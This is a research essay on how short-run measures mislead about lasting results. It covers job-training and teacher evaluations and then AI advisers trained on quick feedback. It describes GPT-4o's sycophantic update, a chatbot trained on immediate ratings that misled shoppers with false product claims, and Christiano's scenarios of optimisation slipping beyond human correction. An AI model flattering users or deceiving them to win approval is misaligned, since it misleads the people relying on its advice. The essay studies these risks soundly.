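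Participants may also have valued something other than pay, such as confidence or company, but that doesn't explain the result well, because the survey asked specifically about jobs. A more serious limitation is that the estimated gains were noisy, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result fits the Cambridge-Somerville study, where most of the men thought the program had helped them, although no follow-up found a clear overall benefit.

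### Professors at the US Air Force Academy

Universities rely heavily on students' ratings of their professors. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, tested whether those ratings, or students' current grades, identify the professors whose students do best later. They used records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007.

The academy is unusually well suited to studying this question. It randomly assigns students to professors in required courses, so strong students can't seek out particular teachers. Everyone taking introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. Each professor grades one exam question for all students, so a lenient professor can do little to raise their own class's scores. All students must then take courses that build on calculus, including physics and several kinds of engineering, even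 if they plan to major in the humanities.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' calculus scores and, separately, on the same students' scores in later courses. Both effects were small but real. A professor one standard deviation above average on either measure raised the corresponding scores by about 0.05 standard deviations.

However, the professors whose students did well in calculus tended to have students who did worse in later courses. When Carrell and West ranked the professors on both measures, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.68. Student ratings had a correlation of +0.36 with the calculus ranking and −0.31 with the later-course ranking. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh in calculus scores.

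The figure of −0.68 probably exaggerates the conflict. Carrell and West also estimated the variance of each effect and the covariance between them, which measures how far they move together. These imply a much weaker correlation:

correlation = −0.0004 ÷ √(0.0028 × 0.0025) ≈ −0.15

The margin of error on the covariance is wide enough that the relationship could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the professors whose students score well in calculus do the most for later learning, but it doesn't prove that they do harm.

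The results by teaching experience make a real conflict more plausible. Students whose professors had more than three years' teaching experience did worse in calculus and better afterward, and both differences were statistically significant. Professors see the exam before they give it, and Carrell and West speculate that newer professors keep closely to the tested material while experienced ones teach it more broadly. Students who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder in the next course.

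The student ratings are hard to defend as a guide to lasting learning. Professors scored higher on "amount you learned in the course" when their students did well in calculus, but lower when their students did well later. In an earlier version of the paper that also covered other subjects, Carrell and West found that ratings predicted current achievement but predicted later achievement poorly. A university that promotes professors on ratings is therefore probably not rewarding them for what students will still know the following year.

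### When short-run measures are useful

*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021), a similar study at the US Naval Academy, reached a more favorable conclusion about exams. The academy also assigns students to instructors at random, and in some courses a committee grades a common final exam while the instructor decides the overall course grade. The study could therefore distinguish instructors who taught more from those who graded generously.

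Instructors who raised their students' exam scores also raised their performance in the next course, and in mathematics the benefit lasted into a third semester of calculus. Instructors who gave easy grades harmed their students' later performance. Insler and colleagues think easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much they need to study.

Lenient grading can't explain the Air Force result, because the professors there had little control over the scores. The two studies may not conflict, though, since the Air Force estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with a positive relationship. The Naval Academy study also covers a wider range of subjects, so it is a better basis for general conclusions about exams.

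Even student ratings contained some useful information. Insler and colleagues collected Naval Academy instructors' ratings from RateMyProfessors, where students score an instructor's overall quality and difficulty. Instructors with higher overall ratings had students who did worse in the next course. But among instructors whom students rated equally difficult, those with higher overall ratings had students who did better. The overall rating seems to reflect both good teaching and easy grading, and an administrator who looks only at that rating can't separate the two.

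Research on younger pupils also supports the use of tests. In 2014 Raj Chetty and colleagues found that elementary and middle school teachers who raised test scores also improved their pupils' adult outcomes, including in the job market. These teachers' effects on test scores fade quickly. Carrell and West cite one study in which about 20% of the effect remained after a year, and another in which about half remained after one year and none after two. Similarly, in Project STAR, kindergarten scores predicted adult earnings better than later scores did.

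The grades teachers give their pupils are much less reliable. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) measured how far each teacher's grades exceeded what pupils' standardized test scores would predict in high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland. Having mathematics and English teachers who graded one standard deviation (SD) more generously than average lowered pupils' test scores the next year by about 0.02 SD. It also reduced high school graduation by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 points in Maryland.

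Denning and colleagues estimate that one such teacher reduces pupils' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching. That figure depends on a long projection, because they observed earnings only up to six years after pupils should have graduated. The schools didn't assign teachers at random, although the researchers' checks suggest their measure of generosity is unbiased.

Teachers who were more willing to pass pupils on the verge of failing raised graduation by 0.2 to 0.5 points but reduced enrollment in bachelor's programs. A district that judged teachers by graduation rates would miss the drop in enrollment.

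The early measures that worked best differ from JTPA's in two ways. Someone other than the teacher usually set or graded the test. Researchers also estimated how much a teacher had added, by assigning students at random or adjusting for the students' earlier achievement, whereas JTPA compared each center's raw results with a target.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure is a good predictor if the people or programs that score well on it tend to do well later. It is a good target if the things people do to raise it also improve later results. A poor predictor misleads officials about which programs work, while a poor target also leads people to change the programs in ways that raise the score without improving later results.

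Heckman and colleagues describe a hypothetical training center with two groups of clients and two services. The gain is the long-run benefit to each client, and the score is the early result that counts toward the center's grade.

| | Classroom training | Help with job hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Gain 100, score 20 | Gain 40, score 40 |
| Group B | Gain 30, score 10 | Gain 40, score 40 |

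A center that cares only about its clients sends group A to the classroom and helps group B look for work. If the groups are the same size, the average gain is 70 and the average score is 30. A center that wants a better grade helps both groups look for work. Its average score rises to 40, but the average gain falls to 40. Anyone who then compared the two groups would find equal scores and equal gains, and couldn't detect the loss from the new data.

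JTPA centers found ways to improve their scores without helping anyone. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, describe centers that waited to enroll some people until they had found a job, so that each counted as a success. When other people did not find work, centers kept them in "job clubs" that did not lead to jobs, and officially released them on dates when their failure would hurt the center's record least.

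Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied strategic reporting in a large government organization and found that it harmed the organization's true goal. One likely reason is that staff who spend time managing the figures have less time for clients.

Such tricks can ruin a measure that used to be informative. A high placement rate may indicate good job-hunting help until centers start enrolling people who already have jobs. Courty and Marschke test for this problem in *A general test for distortions in performance measures* by estimating how closely a measure is related to an organization's true goal before and after the measure is introduced. They found evidence of distortion in data from a public agency.

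Stronger rewards can also improve the rewarded result without improving anything else. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement providers whose contracts moved from partly to fully performance-based pay. Providers appeared to place more of the clients who were easiest to employ, but those clients' jobs did not last longer.

A poor predictor can still be a useful target if rewarding it makes people work harder. If JTPA's grades had made staff work harder and every client had gained an extra $100 as a result, that would have raised the constant a in the earlier equation and left b unchanged. The weak relationships in the JTPA data therefore don't show that clients would have been better off without the grades. There is little direct evidence on effort, but Simon Burgess and colleagues found that rewards raised productivity in small teams at a British government agency, though not in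 large ones.

Heckman and colleagues recommend long-term studies to find which early measures are strongly related to lasting gains. But a measure that predicts those gains well may no longer do so once people are paid for improving it. Agencies would need to repeat the studies once the rewards were in place, and keep repeating them as staff learned to exploit the rules.

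## How could near-term grading shape an AI system's policy advice?

An AI adviser, meaning an AI system whose recommendations people act on, is often graded within minutes, while job training centers waited up to 13 weeks for their results. Suppose a state official asks an AI adviser which preschool program to expand. The developer can train the system on the official's reaction to its recommendation years before anyone knows how the children turned out. If the developer reinforces answers based on quick reactions and early results, the adviser could come to favor programs that look good early.

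Nobody seems to have tested directly whether near-term grading shapes an AI system's policy advice. The case that it could rests on how developers grade their models, the record of past programs, and a few studies of other kinds of advice.

### How developers grade an AI adviser

AI answers are most often graded by whether people approve of them when they read them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

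Graders can instead score answers against a written standard, called a rubric. Experts' time is expensive, so developers often train a second AI system to imitate their scores. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes one such grader. Clinicians, job coaches and family counselors wrote rubrics for harmful advice and scored sample answers, and the researchers trained a small model on the scores. The model correctly distinguished safe from harmful advice 96% of the time, but matched the exact level of harm on a five-point scale only 70% of the time.

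A developer could also wait and measure what happened after people took the advice, but this is rare. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that companies seldom learn whether a conversation later changed what a user did or helped with the problem. Long-delayed results are also hard to train on, because so much else has happened by then that it is unclear which piece of advice caused them.

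For the official's preschool question, the possible grades would arrive roughly as follows.

| Grade | Available after | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The official's approval | Minutes | Whether the memo is clear, useful and welcome |
| Expert or AI grader | Hours or days | Whether the memo meets a rubric |
| Early outcome | About a year | The program's posttest effect |
| Later school outcome | 4 to 8 years | Whether the gain lasted, vanished or reversed |
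| Adult outcome | 15 years or more | Education, earnings, crime |

Even the third row is slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model within a year of launching it. By the time a preschool class had taken its posttest, the version that recommended the program would have been replaced.

Developers use some of these grades to change a model and others only to evaluate it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both. During training, the company scores each answer on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and updates the model to produce more high-scoring answers. To help decide whether to release the finished model, it runs the model through test questions, asks experienced staff to try it, and offers it to a small number of users to see how they like it.

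Grades used in training are a bigger concern than grades used to rank finished models. Training repeats the same small adjustment across a huge number of answers, so it can produce tendencies that nobody intended. Rankings can only be used to choose among models that already exist, but a developer who builds ten candidates and releases the one users like best is also selecting for approval.

### Would reviewers notice bad advice?

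Paul Christiano, who helped develop human feedback training, made the best-known argument that near-term grading could go badly wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he begins by noting that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

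Christiano expects AI to widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. One of his examples is legislation that seems to address real problems and help constituents but doesn't. He thinks people will notice such failures for a while and respond with better measures, but he argues that the system will eventually become too complicated for them to correct.

Critics doubt that things would get that far. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky, gives a historical example. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer chose. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. When Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, the computer prescribed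 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet. The computer had optimized the wrong thing, but the mistake was obvious, and nobody followed the vinegar plan.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a related argument in the comments on *What failure looks like*. If people have AI systems that mostly do what they want, he expects them to use those systems to build better ones and to reverse most of the damage from things like websites that manipulate users for clicks. He doesn't think this guarantees a good outcome. If people lose the power to reverse the damage, he expects them to lose control almost completely.

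A recommendation to expand Tennessee's preschools would have looked sound, because the early test scores and teachers' ratings were good. Dantzig's diet, by contrast, was obviously absurd. A careful reviewer or panel with those early preschool results would have approved the recommendation, and reviewers who were better at judging the evidence they had would have approved it more confidently.

Training can correct that kind of mistake only after someone measures the harm. Christiano's later fictional piece, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, illustrates how this might work. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. When the fraud is discovered, the developer feeds the loss back into training as a large penalty. Later models learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognize as fraud, and to treat the early account balance as only a clue to the real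 goal.

This method suits fraud, because fraud often surfaces within a few years and there are many cases to learn from. But Tennessee's largest deficits took about seven years to appear. They are a single result from one program, and they were found only because researchers kept following the children. Without that kind of follow-up, a developer wouldn't know to penalize the advice that led to the harm.

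The critics can reasonably reply that a reviewer doesn't have to predict a reversal to improve the advice. Most posttest gains shrink, so the reviewer can mark down any memo that treats the early gain as permanent or doesn't mention the lack of long-term evidence. That would make the adviser less overconfident, but it wouldn't show which programs will turn out to do harm.

Christiano is right that reviewers can't correct harm they can't observe, though they can catch plainly absurd recommendations, as Grue_Slinky argues. Christiano's larger fear, that people permanently lose control of society's direction, depends on much stronger assumptions about how powerful and opaque AI becomes. He wrote in the same comments that he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. How often a good early result leads to a bad choice matters more for policy advice.

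### How much would choosing by early results cost?

Suppose an AI adviser recommends whichever program has the larger posttest effect, and it chooses one with 0.50 SD over one with 0.10 SD. In the 29 childhood programs that Hart and colleagues followed into adulthood, each extra SD at posttest went with an extra 0.13 SD in adulthood. The predicted advantage of the adviser's choice is therefore:

(0.50 − 0.10) × 0.13 = 0.052 SD

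That is about three percentage points of college enrollment. The program looked five times as good at posttest, with a lead of 0.40 SD, but almost nine-tenths of that lead should be gone by adulthood. The result depends on which programs and outcomes are included.

| Basis for the slope | Slope | Predicted adult advantage (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 programs | 0.13 | 0.052 |
| Without Perry Preschool | 0.04 | 0.016 |
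| Without Higher Achievement | 0.21 | 0.084 |
| High school completion only (12 programs) | 0.36 | 0.144 |

Every figure in the table is positive, so an adviser that followed the posttest would do a little better than one that chose at random. But the estimates are very uncertain. The p-value of .30 implies a margin of error of at least 0.25 on the first slope, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.15 SD. Larger posttest effects could therefore go with slightly worse adult results.

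They also give little reason to expect serious harm. Hart and colleagues estimate that 95% of programs like these have average adult effects between zero and 0.09 SD. If so, even a poor choice among them would usually waste money without leaving people worse off. But this range covers averages across many outcomes, so it could hide harm on a particular one. The 29 programs also don't include Tennessee's preschools. Overall, the record suggests that early results are a weak guide to later ones, but not that relying on them is systematically harmful.

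Grading on posttests can lead an adviser to miss the better use of a budget. Suppose the program with the 0.50 SD effect costs $10,000 a child and the one with the 0.10 SD effect costs $2,000. Both produce the same posttest gain per dollar, so an adviser graded on posttests would be indifferent between them. Hart and colleagues' full equation, which adds a constant of 0.03 SD to every program's predicted effect, gives adult effects of 0.095 SD and 0.043 SD. For $10,000, the official could give one child an expected 0.095 SD or five children 0.043 SD each, a total of 0.215 SD.

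That comparison relies heavily on the constant, which is uncertain and probably doesn't apply to very slight programs. Without it, the two programs would again be equally good value. But an adviser that took the posttest effects at face value would have no reason to ask whether one program was better value than the other.

### What could optimization add?

The calculation above assumes that the adviser picks from a fixed list of programs that other people designed. An adviser that searches harder for programs, or helps design them, could make early results less informative than they were in the past.

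The more programs an adviser searches, the more luck inflates the highest estimate. Imagine 20 programs that all have a true posttest effect of 0.20 SD, each measured in a trial with a standard error of 0.10 SD. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.39 SD. If the adviser searches 200 such programs, the highest will average about 0.47 SD. In both cases, the recommended program is no better than the others, and its higher estimate is due to chance.

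Designing programs to fit a test could do more damage. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses conditions under which maximizing a stand-in for what we value does harm, and gives test scores as an example of a stand-in for education. For instance, a hypothetical reading program might have 100 hours to divide between general reading lessons and drilling the words on the posttest. Each hour of drilling raises the posttest score twice as much as an hour of lessons, but only the lessons have a lasting effect.

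| Hours of lessons | Hours of drilling | Posttest effect (SD) | Adult effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.60 | 0 |

An adviser rewarded for the posttest effect would recommend 100 hours of drilling. Among these three designs, each extra SD of effect at posttest is associated with an adult effect that is 0.20 SD smaller. Hart and colleagues' slope would not have shown this pattern, because it comes from programs whose designers were mostly trying to help children and used the test as a check.

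Officials can guard against this by letting someone else choose the test and keeping it from the program's designers.

Training an adviser this way is also difficult in practice, because it requires a great many graded answers and a preschool program produces only one posttest result a year. For now, early outcomes are more likely to influence the adviser indirectly, through a rubric. If graders reward memos that recommend programs "with strong evidence", a memo could score well by citing large posttest effects, because most of the evidence on childhood programs comes from around the time they end. This could happen even if the graders had never thought about an evaluation horizon.

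Grading on approval creates a simpler problem, because the adviser can improve its grade without changing the programs. An official who has campaigned for preschool will probably prefer a memo that supports it. If training rewards agreement with officials often enough, the adviser may learn to find out what they want and recommend it.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI thinks short-term approval changed the behavior of one of its models. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

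In the longer account published in May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

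OpenAI's checks before release also failed. The update did well on test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease.

Both sides of the visibility dispute can cite this episode. The problem was obvious within three days of the release, and OpenAI then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version, as Grue_Slinky and Shulman would expect. But people could see the flattery by reading the conversations, whereas nobody reading a memo from the year the Tennessee children attended preschool could have seen their sixth-grade scores. The episode also shows that a company may overrule its experts when the numbers look good, so careful reviewers are not enough if nobody acts on what they report.

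OpenAI's account is decent evidence that rewarding a model for approval can make it more likely to agree with users. But the account does not mention policy recommendations, and it includes no data on what happened to people who took the model's advice. We can only guess how much this tendency would affect a memo full of trial results.

### An AI tutor that raised practice scores

An experiment with high school students shows that good early results from an AI system can hide a later loss. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand mathematics students different kinds of help with practice problems. One group used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version instructed to protect learning by giving hints instead of simply handing over the answer. A comparison group practiced without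 AI, and all the students later worked without it.

| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

The researchers concluded that students with the ordinary chatbot had used it as a crutch and learned less as a result. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that its users, who had done far better in practice, did no better on the later test than students who had practiced alone.

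A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have ranked the tutor first, the ordinary chatbot second and unaided practice last. On the later test, the tutor and unaided practice tied for first and the ordinary chatbot came last. The school would therefore have correctly ranked the tutor above the ordinary chatbot but wrongly ranked the ordinary chatbot above unaided practice.

FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of the growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning.

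These results don't transfer easily to policy advice. The AI harmed the students by doing their thinking for them, whereas a preschool program's effects fade or turn harmful for other reasons. An official might similarly come to rely on an AI adviser and get worse at judging evidence alone, but the experiment did not test that. Bastani and colleagues also had to wait only a short time to detect the harm. A developer evaluating an AI tutor could easily add a later test, but it can't do the same for a program whose effects take 20 years to appear.

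### Do people act on AI advice?

How much this matters depends on whether people follow AI advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether they do in a trial reported by Luettgau and colleagues. It recruited 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it for the same time about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers measured everyone's well-being again and asked whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

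In the advice groups, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. When the chatbot had personal information about the user, the figure rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still followed it.

The advice did not produce a lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on the study's combined scale, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.04, so a large benefit is unlikely.

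Without the hobby group, a developer could easily have reached a different conclusion. On a five-point scale, people who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who did not, and their well-being improved more. But the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who act on advice may be more motivated to change anyway, or may want to tell researchers that things went well. As in the Cambridge-Somerville study, participants' own reports could not replace a comparison group.

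The trial also tested a safety grader, the model trained on experts' scores, which screened every message. A later review found that only 0.09% of the messages the chatbot had generated were potentially harmful. The advice was excellent by that standard, but it helped people no more than a chat about gardening might have. The rubrics covered harm, so a good score didn't show that the advice was useful.

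The trial relied on people's own reports and covered a single conversation with one model from 2024. An individual can start going to bed earlier on a chatbot's suggestion, but an official who wants to expand a preschool program needs a budget, support from colleagues and usually approval from a legislature. The 75% figure shows that people are willing to act on AI advice in their own lives, but it is little evidence of how often governments would do so or whether the programs they chose would help anyone.

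The trial, the tutoring experiment and OpenAI's account also can't show how much a longer horizon would have improved the advice, because none of them compared two advisers trained on results from different horizons.

### Reasons for less concern

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public writing, including research on fade-out. Bailey and colleagues note that fade-out has received substantial attention in early childhood education, and their article answers common questions about it for general readers. An official who asks a current model whether preschool gains last will probably get a competent summary.

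A model's recommendations don't depend only on what it knows, though. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The research on fade-out is also mixed enough that a model could tell different officials what they want to hear. It could write a memo citing Perry and Boston for an official who supports preschool, and one citing Tennessee and the Head Start Impact Study for an official who opposes it. Every sentence in both memos could be accurate, and both officials might rate them highly.

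Expert graders are a more practical safeguard because they can reward caution without waiting for adult outcomes. A rubric could require every memo to reduce the posttest effect before projecting it forward, report whether anyone has followed participants into adulthood, and give the strongest evidence against the recommendation. Any competent evaluator could check these points in an hour. A developer could also train the adviser on old programs whose long-run results are known.

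Such a rubric would fix only some mistakes. Experts disagree about why Tennessee's program failed, so they would disagree about which new programs carry the same risk. An AI adviser might also learn to attach the same warning to every recommendation, which would earn points for caution without helping an official choose, so graders would need to reward warnings that distinguish one program from another. Even then, the developer would have to give the experts' scores enough weight, which OpenAI did not do with its testers in April 2025.

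Human advisers face many of the same incentives. A consultant wants the client to be happy with the report, and a minister wants results before the next election. The JTPA grades led training centers to manage their figures, with no AI involved. Christiano writes that existing institutions already favor goals that are easy to measure. An AI system's advice therefore has to be compared with the advice officials get now, and a system that routinely mentioned fade-out could well be an improvement.

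### When many governments ask the same model

An AI adviser can have many more clients than a human consultant. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company has acknowledged that it has a responsibility because so many people depend on one system for guidance.

Suppose 50 governments each ask an adviser whether to expand a certain program, and each adviser has a 10% chance of wrongly recommending it. If the advisers are independent, about five governments would make the mistake on average, and the chance that all 50 would is practically zero. If all the governments consult the same model and it gives them the same answer, the expected number of mistakes is still five, but there is a 90% chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 10% chance that all of them do.

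Real advice would fall somewhere in between. Officials ask different questions and give the model different facts, and a model that tends to agree with its users would give them different answers. Human advisers are not independent either, since they read the same famous studies. When someone discovers an error in a shared model, the developer can correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its update, while 50 consultants might go on giving the same bad advice for years. But withdrawing a model doesn't reverse what governments have already done on its recommendation, such as opening preschools.

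Uniform advice could also make mistakes harder to discover. If every Canadian province had adopted Quebec's child care program in the same year, economists would have had no comparison group and might have mistaken the harm to children for a national trend. Governments can avoid this by using a lottery to admit children while places are scarce, and an AI adviser could recommend the lottery along with the program.

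## Can AI advice be trained or tested against long-run results?

AI developers can't wait twenty years for preschoolers to grow up before updating a model, so researchers have tried substitutes, such as simulating the consequences of advice, asking users to rate it again after acting on it, and having models forecast the results of trials. Some of these methods improve advice whose consequences appear within days or months. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on a social program whose effects take a decade to appear.

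### Simulated hindsight

In ordinary human feedback training, raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moved the rating to after the decision. A chatbot answered a shopper's questions about three products, the shopper decided whether to buy, and a simulator determined whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. A rater then chose the better of two conversations. During training, a larger language model played the shopper, the simulator and the rater.

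The researchers scored each decision by what the shopper ended up with. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1, and buying a more expensive suitable product scored less.

A model trained on immediate ratings learned to please shoppers by misleading them. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average decision score was −0.71. In one example it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A model trained with simulated hindsight got a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher decision score, 0.18.

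Liang and colleagues then tried two such chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer with only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the better one. The chatbots differed mainly in when their raters judged them, so this is unusually direct evidence that a longer horizon can improve advice. But the models were small, and the 200 people saw only ten shopping scenarios, with answers generated in advance.

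### When the simulator is wrong too

The simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to discourage lying. It predicts the outcome without seeing what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot can't make the predicted outcome look better by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, the decision score was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 with a larger model.

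This was an easy test, however, because the simulator only had to check a product list to see whether a product had a certain feature. An AI adviser on preschool and its simulator would both rely on the same incomplete research. Suppose both had learned, before Tennessee's sixth-grade results came out, that preschool gains fade but never reverse. The adviser recommends expanding the program, the simulator predicts a harmless fade-out, and the rater approves. Training would then reinforce the mistake, even though the adviser had no reason to exaggerate. A simulator from another company would help only if it made different mistakes.

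Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as raters see further ahead. If raters see N periods of consequences, the largest possible error in comparing two advisers is:

maximum error = γ^(N+1) × (best − worst result per period) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight on each period relative to the one before. If each year counts 3% less than the last, γ is 0.97. Looking one year ahead then misses up to 94% of the possible difference, and looking twenty years ahead still misses up to 53%. A simulator can easily add years, but the guarantee depends on its predictions for those years being correct.

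*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) warns that errors in near-term predictions can grow when researchers use those predictions to make later ones. If a simulator is set to retain 60% of a gain each year but only 50% actually survives, its forecast will be 1.2 times the true effect after one year and about 2.5 times after five.

### Asking users again later

A developer could avoid simulation by asking real users for a second rating later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for travel advice rates the conversation when it ends. If a booking confirmation later arrives by email, the extension asks whether the advice influenced the decision and whether the person would now rate the conversation differently. Users can also choose to share what they browsed in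 between.

Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave second ratings to 71 of 182 conversations. Their trust in the advice changed (p = .045), mostly downward, often because they had checked other sources. This is weak evidence of a general pattern. People rated six qualities, and with six unrelated tests the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. The extension didn't train a model on the second ratings, so the study can't show whether doing so would improve its advice.

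Delayed ratings suit advice that users can check for themselves, such as a hotel recommendation. They are much less useful for social programs, because users still don't see what would have happened without the program. Participants' own reports were misleading for the same reason in the Cambridge-Somerville study and the UK advice trial. An official in Tennessee who rated the preschool advice again after a year would have seen good test scores and probably raised the rating.

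### Simulated economies and businesses

Simulated economies can show an AI system the delayed effects of a series of decisions. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model to six macroeconomic models, which are sets of equations for how output, inflation and similar quantities respond to policy. The language model chooses a policy action, such as a change in interest rates, then receives the economy's next state and a reward based on how close inflation and output are to their targets. Some effects arrive several quarters after the action.

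Before training anything, Dubey and colleagues tried a few actions by hand. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the short-horizon loss, which measures distance from the targets, from 216 to 219, and a larger cut raised it to 248. They call this a "reward-horizon inversion", in which a policy gets a bad grade now even though it might stabilize the economy later. A model graded this way could learn that doing nothing is safest. However, they did not show that the cuts eventually improved the economy, so the inversion is still a hypothesis.

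Delay also makes it hard to tell which action caused a result. One common training method compares the total rewards of several complete runs, so it gives a good early decision and a bad later one in the same run equal credit. Another method trains a second model to estimate how promising each intermediate situation is, so it can credit the decisions separately. Dubey and colleagues expect this method to do better as delays lengthen, but their tables of training results are still blank. There is no evidence yet that training in these economies improves policy advice.

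*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested AI models in a simpler simulator, where they bought stock for a produce wholesaler over 90 simulated days. If the wholesaler delivers less than a restaurant ordered, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. Of 16 leading models, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

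The models often failed to act on the delayed effect even when they noticed it. Nine of the models went through 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. They noted the connection in 69 of those quarters, but also protected every customer within three days in only 12 of those 69. An AI adviser that can explain fade-out may likewise ignore it when making a recommendation.

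Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model on records from four simulated businesses. In early attempts, rewarding the model for daily stocking raised its daily scores but lowered its results over the full 90 days. The researchers trained the final version by starting it from saved points in earlier runs, then tested it on a business that was not in its training data. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so chance could explain the increase.

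An AI adviser trained in a simulator can learn only the consequences that the designers knew to include. Bansal and colleagues could write a rule that customers order less after being disappointed, but nobody knows a rule for predicting which preschools will lower sixth-grade scores. Developers could train an adviser in several simulators with different assumptions and favor programs that do reasonably well in all of them. That would probably make the adviser more cautious, but it wouldn't show which assumptions are correct.

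### Theory as a yardstick

When long-run results are missing but experts agree on a theory of good long-run decisions, a developer can compare the AI's advice with that theory. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave them to GPT-5.2 and simulated people who followed its answers every year from age 22 until death. Their benchmark was life-cycle theory, which describes how people should save and invest when their pay, investment returns and length of life are uncertain.

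The advice was mostly sensible. It would lead more than 99% of people to own stocks, mainly through diversified funds, and give nearly everyone over 30 a substantial savings buffer. But people who followed it would cut spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings, and would spend too little in retirement. A more technical request that mentioned life-cycle planning improved the advice on spending but did not make the model rebalance investments more actively.

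Simulations that used only men's requests ended with about 5% more wealth at retirement than those that used only women's. This gap built up over forty years, so checking one answer at a time could easily miss it.

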